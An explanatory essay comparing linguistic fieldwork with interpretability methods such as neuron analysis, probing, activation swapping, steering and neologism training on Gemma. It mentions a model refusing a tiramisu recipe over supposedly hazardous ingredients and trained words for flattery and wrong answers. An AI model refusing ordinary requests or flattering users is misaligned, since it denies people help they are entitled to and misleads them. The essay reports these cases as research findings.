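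One surveyor might give positions on a map in terms of north and east, and another in terms of north-east and north-west. Both can describe every place, but their axes differ. The difference can be larger with more dimensions. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular directions can cover exactly the same space even though no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. So an unstable feature may be a sign that the model represents something in that region, but the activations alone don't determine how to divide that region into categories.

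It therefore makes sense to train several autoencoders and start with the features that recur. Recurrence isn't enough, though, because a method can also find the same thing every time in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that autoencoders, probes and even some causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had made so many comparisons that some were bound to succeed by chance.

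With text, chance may not be the only reason. Language already contains many patterns, and a random network can preserve many of them, as the untrained arithmetic network preserved the last digit of its input. A word such as *lion* will tend to produce similar activations each time it appears, whatever the weights. A useful control is to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model and discount any features that also appear there.

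Anthropic's interpretability team did much to popularise autoencoders. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but that over the past year it has shifted its priorities towards research with nearer-term uses in safety. Some other researchers have gone back to the components that models already have.

### Back to the neurons

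Each layer of a typical language model contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron computes a single number from the current activation, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back into the activation. Neurons are an attractive place to look for a model's own categories because they are part of the model, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a dictionary size, a penalty or a seed.

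Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one well-known image model, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. An autoencoder was supposed to separate these concepts.

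In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. The essay divides each neuron into two *poles*, its positive and its negative activations. It estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model. Jobs that seem unrelated are often connected by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

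A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), measured how much the weak activations matter. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a Qwen model that it studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's processing as sparsely as autoencoders do, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders.

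*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word *John* both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

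It isn't obvious whether that neuron does one thing or several, because it has one effect on the output, promoting *John*, but is activated by at least two kinds of text that share only a name. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. Researchers who work with neurons therefore still have to make choices, but they don't have to invent the units.

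The sharpest criticism so far comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). The group points out that the companion study's figures on weak activations come from one model. It repeated the test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the three other families the group compared.

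inneratom-ai raises a second problem, about *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many specialised blocks. The neurons in such a block look very selective, but this may be largely because the model has already sorted the tokens that reach them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead, in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the result might differ.

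Neither result contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But if a model uses 286,000 neurons on a single token, each neuron contributes very little to how the model processes that token. A model-native category such as "things that can want something" could easily depend on thousands of neurons that each have a clear description that doesn't mention the category.

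The answer may also differ between parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the activations passed between layers, where many more features share limited space, but not in the neurons. If so, neurons could be sensible units for describing what a layer does, but the activations that most probes use would still need to be separated into features.

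Neurons work fairly well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly what we would expect if neurons reflect the model's own categories and "harmful" is a human one.

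### Looking for something that behaves like truth

With all these methods, researchers group activations first and interpret the groups afterwards. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a small team of alignment researchers, proposes starting instead with the relations a concept must satisfy, then searching the model for anything that satisfies them.

The main example is a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 for finding what a model takes to be true. They didn't tell the probe which statements were true. Instead, they gave it pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trained it to reduce:

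*L = [p(x) − (1 − p(not x))]² + [the smaller of p(x) and p(not x)]²*

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if *p* is the probability that a statement is true. Without the second term, the probe could satisfy this by outputting 0.5 for every statement. With both terms, the loss is 0.01 for a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8. The resulting probe's outputs agreed quite well with whether the statements were true.

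Sapir's method with paper clips was loosely analogous. He fixed the relations between family members and left the Yana terms open. The approach is most appealing when nobody can supply labels. For example, if a model ranks possible outcomes by how good they are, we don't know the ranking, so we can't train an ordinary probe to find it. But a ranking has to be consistent. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C, and a researcher can search for a feature that behaves this way.

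Different concepts can satisfy the same relations. "Most people believe this" and "the author of this text believes this" also tend to flip when a statement is negated. Hänni admits that this problem is worse for preferences, because ranking gambles by the expected value of *any* quantity, such as the number of teapots, would satisfy every requirement. Adding more relations narrows the search but may not identify the right feature. Haspelmath's comparative concepts, such as "dative", have the same limitation.

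Someone also has to know the relations beforehand. The method could find a model's unfamiliar version of a familiar concept, such as an odd ranking of outcomes, but not a concept whose role nobody had thought of. Hänni's proposal was theoretical, and the team had not yet run the new experiments suggested in it.

### Who names the groups?

A search without labels usually produces thousands of numbered groups or features, which are of little use until somebody says what they are. People can't read through them all, so language models now do most of the naming. Neuronpedia is a public library of model components. Its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced in November that the library had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations contributed by users.

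The usual procedure is to collect texts that strongly activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. Pike made a similar guess when he wrote "Hi" on the whiteboard beside an unfamiliar greeting, but he then checked his guesses with the speaker, a step this procedure lacks.

Labels depend heavily on what the labeller sees. Sharma and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to name their groups without showing it the surrounding code, and it labelled the symbol *<* an "opening bracket" when the code was using it to restrict a type. The automatic description of the neuron that adds *John* didn't mention John, because such descriptions cover what activates a neuron and not what it does next. Cammarata's tools had a related problem with a neuron for the *Titanic*. The neuron seemed to have several unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding words, but it was often responding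 where the next word would be *boat*.

Human categories can also be reintroduced by limiting labels to a fixed list. *ConceptX* (2022) helps annotators by automatically tagging groups with existing linguistic categories wherever these fit. Sharma and colleagues let the labeller write freely but then reduced its 1,724 distinct labels to 43 standard tags. They set aside 21 groups as having an "unclear behavioral role". Merging labels makes results easier to count, but groups that are separate in the model may end up with the same name. One expert preferred GPT-4o's semantic labels to human-written ones 83% of the time, but a labeller can describe familiar categories better than people do without being better at noticing unfamiliar ones.

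Researchers do test descriptions. In Paulo and Belrose's version of the test, a language model reads a description and 200 passages, 100 that activate the feature and 100 that don't, and has to identify the ones that activate it. The average score for their dictionaries of 32,000 features was 0.72.

For example, suppose a feature works like *kkita*. Of the 100 passages that activate it, 50 are about things like cassettes going into cases and 50 are about things like rings going onto fingers. The labeller describes the feature as "putting things into containers", which fits only the cassette passages. If the other 100 passages in the test are random text about weather and football, the description gets only the 50 ring passages wrong and scores 150 out of 200, or 0.75, slightly better than average. If 50 of the random passages were instead about apples going into bowls, the description would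 get those wrong too and score 0.50, no better than guessing.

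## How can controlled contrasts test whose category it is?

Passages about apples going into bowls showed that the label "putting things into containers" was faulty. They were a useful test because the label covers them too, and they differ from the cassette passages mainly in that the things fit more loosely. In a *controlled contrast*, a researcher compares cases that differ in one respect to find out whether that difference matters. Linguists do this with sounds and sentences, and interpretability researchers do it with prompts and activations.

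### Changing one sound

English speakers pronounce the *t* in *top* with a puff of air and the *t* in *stop* without one. No two English words differ only in that puff of air, but the Thai words *taa* ("eye") and *thaa* ("to smear") do.

Two words that differ in a single sound, like *sip* and *zip*, form a *minimal pair*. If swapping the sounds changes the word, the distinction matters in that language and is therefore emic.

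Failing to find a pair is weaker evidence than finding one, because English has very few pairs like *thigh* and *thy*, and a linguist with a short word list could miss them all. To show that two sounds count as one, linguists also check where each occurs. The plain *t* follows *s* and the puffed *t* begins words, so English speakers never have to choose between them.

### Changing a sentence or its situation

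Bohnemeyer divides elicitation into a stimulus, a task and a response. With a stimulus kit, the stimulus is usually a picture and the task is to describe it. To test a meaning more closely, linguists can ask whether a sentence fits a given situation. AnderBois and Henderson (2013) specify in *Linguistically establishing discourse context* that linguists should already know the sentence is grammatical, so that a rejection reflects the sentence's meaning.

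For example, Yukatek has a compound verb, *túup+ùust*, literally "extinguish-blow", which looks like English "blow out". But speakers see no contradiction in "She extinguish-blew the candle, but it didn't go out." Bohnemeyer concludes that the verb means blowing at something as if to put it out. A translation would have hidden this, because the candle usually does go out.

Situations can also separate what a word means from what people normally assume when they hear it. Yukatek speakers who hear "The marble went up the plank" assume that the marble moved. But a speaker who first mentions that the plank moved can use the same verb when the marble stayed still. The verb's meaning therefore does not include the marble's movement.

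Matthewson (2022), in *Semantic fieldwork*, describes two ways to build such tests, with examples from Gitksan, a language of British Columbia:

- **Keep the situation and change the sentence.** Nobody has offered to bring fry bread to a dinner, and you decide to offer. A sentence with the future marker *dim* works, but adding *yukw* makes it unsuitable. One speaker explained that the longer version only announces that you are bringing the bread.
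- **Keep the sentence and change the situation.** The word *gat* marks "Florence went riding yesterday" as something the speaker heard from someone else. Florence might have told the speaker before the ride that she would go, or afterwards that she had gone. The sentence was acceptable both times, so *gat* does not depend on whether the report came before the ride.

The *gat* result is null but useful, because Gitksan speakers do reject sentences that don't fit, as they did with the offer.

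### Speakers answer and linguists analyse

In these tests, the linguist analyzes what speakers observe about their language. *Elicitation* (Erlewine, 2016), a handout for students, lists questions that a linguist shouldn't ask, such as "Is that a past tense verb?" and "Are there masculine and feminine nouns?" A speaker needs no training to judge whether a sentence sounds right, but needs a theory of the language to answer these questions. A bilingual speaker might well borrow that theory from English grammar lessons.

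The linguist also has to work out why a speaker said yes or no. Speakers may accept a bad sentence because they misheard it or want to help, so Erlewine recommends asking "Would you ever say...?" rather than "Can I say...?" They may also reject a good sentence for reasons unrelated to grammar. Matthewson reports that a Hausa speaker rejected a well-formed sentence meaning "Audu is cooking beans" because Audu is a man's name and, the speaker explained, men don't cook. Without that comment, a linguist might have blamed the grammar. Such comments are valuable clues, but they don't replace the linguist's own analysis.

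Language models can also comment on their own judgements, and there is reason for similar caution about what they say. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can calculate the probability it assigns to a whole sentence without asking it anything. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared these probabilities with 21 models' answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

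Song and colleagues also found that, after accounting for similarity between models, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of other models. For instance, they predicted the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random start about as well. The answers still contained real knowledge of English but gave no sign that a model could inspect the knowledge behind its own probabilities. Newer models may do better, but researchers can't assume that they do.

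### Paired prompts

The closest counterpart to a minimal pair is a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used this method to test whether models understand stress. If someone asks, "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both sentences are fine on their own, so only the question makes one better. The test has four steps:

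1. Write a context and two sentences that differ only in which word is stressed. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.
2. Show the model the context and both sentences, and ask which sentence is better.
3. Swap the order of the sentences and ask again, then combine the probabilities of the answers. This cancels any preference for the sentence that comes first.
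4. Repeat the test without the context.

The best of 17 models, Gemma 4 31B, chose correctly 95.3% of the time. Without the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, probably because some words are more likely to carry stress than others. The contexts raised scores by much more than this bias could explain.

So the models treat the two sentences differently depending on the context. To test whether they had learned only how people use bold and italics, Pasternak replaced these familiar markers with random strings of punctuation around the stressed word. Every model still gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance would predict, which suggests that their category includes more than the familiar markers.

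The experiment also shows that a null result can be misleading. Small models did badly when asked to choose, even though their probabilities favoured the right sentence. A researcher who had only asked them would have concluded that they couldn't make the distinction. Large Gemma models did much better when asked than when judged by their probabilities. Pasternak suggests that probabilities reflect how a model produces sentences, while questions test how it interprets them, and that neither is the one true measure.

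### Erasing a property

Paired prompts show which differences affect a model's output, but not which part of its processing is responsible. To find out, researchers intervene on the activations. *Amnesic probing* removes a property from them and measures whether the model gets worse at its ordinary task:

1. Train a probe to check that the activations contain the property.
2. Find the directions that carry it. One simple method takes the average activation for each class and subtracts the average for all the others.
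3. Remove these directions. For a single direction *u* of length 1, the new activation is *h′ = h − (h·u)u*, which no longer varies along *u*.
4. Let the model continue from *h′* and measure its accuracy.
5. For comparison, remove the same number of random directions.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but erasing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Prediction accuracy was this high because the input included the word BERT had to predict. The null result means that BERT's last step didn't depend on the information in that form, but Elazar and colleagues point out that earlier layers may already have used it.

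A drop in accuracy needs the comparison in step 5. The original method trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another and repeated this until probes failed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared it with the averages in step 2:

| Information erased | Method | Directions | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
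|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical role | repeated probes | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| grammatical role | class averages | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| part of speech | class averages | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |

The drop to 8.7% is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles, because random removal did more damage. BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so removing 779 random directions probably left almost nothing. The more precise method gives a smaller drop but much better evidence, because removing 41 random directions had little effect.

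Even a well-controlled drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model has the linguist's category, because erasing "subject" also removes anything that reliably accompanies subjects, such as coming early in the sentence. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore gave the correct labels back and retrained the final stage, and accuracy recovered to about 97%. The recovery supports the linguist's label, though the retraining may have raised accuracy in other ways too.

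### Swapping activations

Researchers can also copy part of the model's activation on one input into its run on another. Suppose a model continues "The king from Paris said that" with *he* and "The queen from Paris said that" with *she*. The researcher saves the activation at "queen", runs the king sentence with that activation in place of the one at "king", and checks whether *she* becomes more likely than *he*.

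Swapping the whole activation transfers everything the model has computed about the queen. To test a single direction *u*, the researcher changes only the amount of *u* in the king's activation *h* to match the queen's activation *h*ₛ:

*ĥ = h + (u·h*ₛ* − u·h)u*

If the pronoun changes, this part of the activation is enough to change it. If the pronoun stays the same, the model may store the information at another word or layer, or in several places.

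Researchers often find *u* by training it to make swaps produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this method can mislead them. They gave four language models artificial pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, and so could play no part in the models' normal answers. When they trained directions on the altered models, 81–100% of the successful pronoun swaps got most of their effect from the artificial pathways.

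Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in unaltered models. They limited each later neuron to the range of values seen in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in a test with singular and plural verbs, but that test deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real information. The check is also less reliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only their combination is abnormal. The problem can occur, but there is little sign that it undermines ordinary swaps in the older models.

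### Steering

Steering adds a direction instead of copying a value. The researcher collects two sets of prompts and subtracts the average activation for one set from the average for the other to get a direction *v*. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength. If *v* captures formality, increasing *α* should make the output steadily more formal, and a negative *α* should make it less formal.

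Real results can be much messier. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) steered models along a candidate direction for dishonesty. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 60 answers at each strength:

| Strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |

A push of one unit in *either* direction raised errors by about 25 points, the same increase that comparing only the two ends would show. Some of the steered output was also incoherent, so the push may simply have disrupted the model. The paper sensibly draws no conclusion about whether the direction causes dishonesty.

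In an earlier version of the experiment, two of the seven runs showed exactly zero effect. Both showed an effect once the researchers scaled the push to the size of each model's activations. A null steering result may therefore mean only that the push was too weak.

It may also mean that the label covers several things. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less reliably when the differences between paired prompts point in different directions. If formal legal prose differs from chat in one way and a formal wedding invitation differs in another, the average of those differences may represent neither. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the two sets of activations are well separated, but this correlation doesn't show that the model normally uses the steering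 direction.

### States a model never normally enters

Even a modest intervention can produce an activation that no text would produce, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

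Steering can also move activations away from where they normally lie. In a model that arranges the days of the week in a circle, pushing an activation straight from Monday towards Thursday takes it through the middle of the circle, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that follows the curve on which the model's activations normally lie. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the decline in output quality under stronger steering by assuming that stronger pushes take activations further from their normal region.

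Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from normal activations, which don't affect later layers, from those that activate hidden pathways. Checking how unusual an altered activation looks isn't enough to tell them apart. In Liu and Chen's pronoun test, swaps that succeeded through artificial pathways tended to produce activations closer to normal than other successful swaps did. Penalising abnormal activity in later layers worked better. In GPT-2, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on artificial pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

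Linguistic fieldworkers have a similar dispute. Aikhenvald, who prefers to record everyday speech, objects that elicitation tends to give artificial results. Matthewson replies that relying only on such recordings is like studying gravity by waiting for apples to fall from trees. Both points apply to models. Researchers can use interventions to answer questions that ordinary text leaves open, but the results are more convincing when small changes are enough and when paired prompts, which don't intervene on the activations, support the same conclusion.

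### Formal language or long words?

The following example shows how these tests fit together. All its numbers are invented.

A feature responds strongly to contracts, with an average activation of 8, and weakly to text messages, with an average of 2. An automatic labeller calls it "formal language". But contracts also contain longer words. To separate the two explanations, the researcher writes 100 texts of each of four kinds:

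| | Long words | Short words |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | 8 | 3 |
| **Informal** | 6 | 2 |

An informal text with long words might be "omg congratulations everybody, absolutely unbelievable", and a formal one with short words might be "We thank you for the gift." The *main effect* of a factor is the average difference it makes:

- Formality: (8 + 3)/2 − (6 + 2)/2 = 1.5
- Word length: (8 + 6)/2 − (3 + 2)/2 = 4.5

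The original gap between contracts and text messages was 6, the sum of these effects. Word length accounts for three quarters of the gap, so "long words" is a better label than "formal language".

Formality still has some effect, which depends on word length: it adds 2 when the words are long (8 − 6) and 1 when they are short (3 − 2). The difference between these effects, 1, is the *interaction*. If each average has a standard error of 0.2, then each main effect has a standard error of 0.2 and the interaction has one of 0.4. The researcher can be confident of the main effects, but should collect more texts before drawing conclusions from the interaction.

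So far, the researcher knows what activates the feature but not how it affects the model's output. To find out, the researcher can increase the feature slightly and measure how the odds of one next word against another change. *Elephant* and *dog* differ greatly in length but little in formality, while *dine* and *nosh* have the same length but differ in formality. Suppose that, over many such pairs, steering triples the odds of the longer word but multiplies the odds of the more formal word by only 1.1, and that random directions of the same size have almost no effect on either. In that case, the feature promotes long words as well as responding to them.

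If steering changed neither kind of pair, the results in the table would still hold. The feature would respond to long words, but the researcher would have no evidence that the model uses it to choose words.

### Who chose the contrast?

A controlled contrast can impose a category even when the researcher runs it perfectly. The four cells could only give evidence for formality, word length or both, because the researcher chose to vary only those two. But long words also tend to be rare, to come from Latin and to consist of several tokens, and the feature might track any of these. Similarly, an English-speaking linguist who doesn't notice the puff of air might never compare *taa* with *thaa*.

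Trained swaps have an extra problem, because the researcher decides what the swapped part should mean and training then searches for a direction that produces the predicted result. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that a sufficiently flexible mapping could match any network to any algorithm. Such a match would provide no information about the network.

Aikhenvald warns that linguists who start from hypotheses risk imposing their native language on others. Matthewson answers that this confuses a starting hypothesis with a final analysis, since the researcher can revise or abandon the hypothesis after testing it. This answer holds only if some result could contradict the hypothesis. It therefore helps to include a rival explanation in every contrast, preferably one that came from reading examples and not from the same list of familiar labels.

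Researchers also need to check for unplanned differences between paired texts. They often have a language model write the pairs, and it may change more than they asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos when asked to change a text's sentiment or some other attribute. The researchers were studying reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and a higher score might have reflected better spelling. They therefore rewrote each text twice, for example from negative to positive and back to negative, and compared the two rewrites, since both had corrected spelling.

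In the invented example, suppose the rewriter always prefers long words. Making a short, informal text formal would raise the feature from 2 to 8, an apparent effect of 6. Making that rewrite informal again would keep the long words and lower the feature to 6, so the two rewrites would differ by 2. The true effect for a text with short words is 1, so this estimate is much closer but still wrong. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes the unplanned changes don't interact with the planned one, but here word length interacts with formality. The researcher could detect the problem by measuring word length in the rewrites.

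The other safeguard is to commit to a prediction before seeing the result. After the first experiment, Pasternak suspected that the large models' probabilities had been less accurate than their answers because the models rarely produce unprompted bold or italics. If so, random punctuation should lower the accuracy of the probabilities more than that of the answers. It did, and the number of cases in which the answers were significantly more accurate rose from five to twelve. Because the prediction could easily have failed, its success is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the first results.

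To test whether the feature tracks length or rarity, the researcher could write down predictions for short, rare words like *lynx* and long, common ones like *government*. If the feature tracks length, it should activate on *government* but not *lynx*, and if it tracks rarity, it should do the reverse. If it responds to *archbishop* and *magistrate* but to neither *lynx* nor *government*, both labels are wrong, and the researcher has to go back to reading examples.

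## Have models been shown to hold concepts that people lack?

If every familiar label for a feature fails its tests, the model may be using a concept that people lack. Whether anyone has found such a concept depends on how we define a concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as any property whose value for an input depends on some function of the machine. By this definition, "Neuron 1383 fires" would count as a concept, so every large model holds thousands of concepts that people lack.

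The answer depends on the sense in which people lack a concept. It may be *unfamiliar*, meaning that people have it but don't use it in this setting. It may be *unnamed*, as *kkita* is in English, but easy to explain in a sentence or two. Or it may be *absent* from human thought, meaning that nobody had it until a model supplied it. The best-known cases are surprising, but they mostly involve unfamiliar or unnamed concepts, and none clearly shows that a model holds an absent one.

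### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that the two need new shared words. Successful words have a convenient level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because it would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Words also combine, so anyone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse".

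Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but compare relying on long descriptions to having to describe a house every time you want to mention one. They also give the example of Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time and through experience, which "affection" translates badly. But an English speaker can learn roughly what *jeong* means from that description. The argument therefore supports naming a model's concepts for convenience, but it doesn't show that people lack any of them.

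### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put the proposal into practice with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. A *neologism* is a newly coined word. Their method has six steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that training can't change any of its existing weights.
2. Add one new word, *w*, to its vocabulary. The list of numbers for *w* starts as a copy of the one for an ordinary word such as "accurate".
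3. Take a question, add "Give me a *w* answer", and pair it with one answer that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. For the concept "single sentence", the first answer is one sentence long and the second is Gemma's usual long reply.
4. Adjust only the numbers for *w*, so that the first kind of answer becomes more likely and the second less likely. Hewitt and colleagues used 2,100 examples for each of seven concepts.
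5. Ask the model what *w* means, either by requesting synonyms or by asking for a description. They call this *self-verbalization*.
6. Replace *w* in the prompt with the model's own synonym or description, and measure whether the answers change in the same way. This is *plug-in evaluation*.

Step 6 matters because a model can produce a plausible definition of almost anything. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples that a word or description closes:

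*gap closed = (new score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)*

A result above 100% means that Gemma went further than the examples did.

| Concept | Learned word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
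| refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

Some of Gemma's descriptions were apt, even though it was given examples of how to answer but no definition. For example, it described the word for wrong answers as "like a digital shrug".

The 83% for long descriptions depends on more than Gemma's self-knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the replies with Gemma's ordinary ones and write a single instruction. Gemini could therefore have based the instruction on how Gemma behaved as well as on what it reported. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may simply have used more often in its replies.

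### Asking for a "lack" answer

In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team took this for a failure until they tried the word out. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. By the formula above, "lack" closed 65% of the gap in length between Gemma's usual replies and the training examples. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed the ingredients in one-word sentences.

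The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they affect models similarly, but people see no connection between them. Both models come from Google, so something shared in their training might explain why the effect carried over. Testing the word on another company's models would help check that explanation.

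Whether an odd word shortens answers depends on the word. Gemma also suggested "record" for single-sentence answers, but using it closed none of the gap.

Some of the other strange synonyms may be left over from the words that training started with, rather than reflecting how Gemma understands the concepts. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's top synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Repeating the training from several starting words would show which synonyms persist.

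The researchers chose all seven concepts, and all are familiar. They were surprised that Gemma associated "lack" with brevity, though even that makes some sense in hindsight, since a "lack" answer could be one that lacks most of what an answer usually contains. Hewitt adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone, so the new word apparently captured something that "single sentence" left out. English already has a word for that tone, "terse", so the category isn't new even though the association is unfamiliar.

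### Words for a model's own judgements

Two other experiments used concepts that a model defined. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" ones. The "not good" reply to a request for tiramisu was a refusal that warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often Gemma's lowest-rated answers, so the word reflected something about its standards, but people who want a recipe would also rate a refusal badly.

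The later study trained a new word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. This is closer to a category that people lack, since nobody could reliably sort answers this way by reading them. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. The category is easy to define, though it has no short name. It is harder to say what else these answers have in common, and Gemma's success in producing them doesn't settle that.

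### Can the model recognise what its new word describes?

In follow-up work, the new words look more like labels for familiar concepts. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B, where a new word consists of 4,096 numbers. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and its synonyms were ordinary words such as "brief" and "succinct". Their word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%, with synonyms such as "childlike" and "simple".

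Mistral also produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily" when describing child-friendly answers. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to output the model's new word, so they may not be names of machine concepts. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, Park and colleagues had allowed the model to output that word, but had not trained it to do so.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports a more serious limitation. It tested whether two Qwen models could use a new word to recognise a behaviour in an answer, and to pick which of two answers showed more of it. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a *w* answer" failed these tests in 11 of 12 settings. Words trained with several kinds of question, such as whether an answer contains *w*, nearly always passed. So a model can follow a word as an instruction without being able to sort examples by it.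 This weakens the case for treating every successful new word as a category the model holds, and is a good reason to test recognition as well as control.

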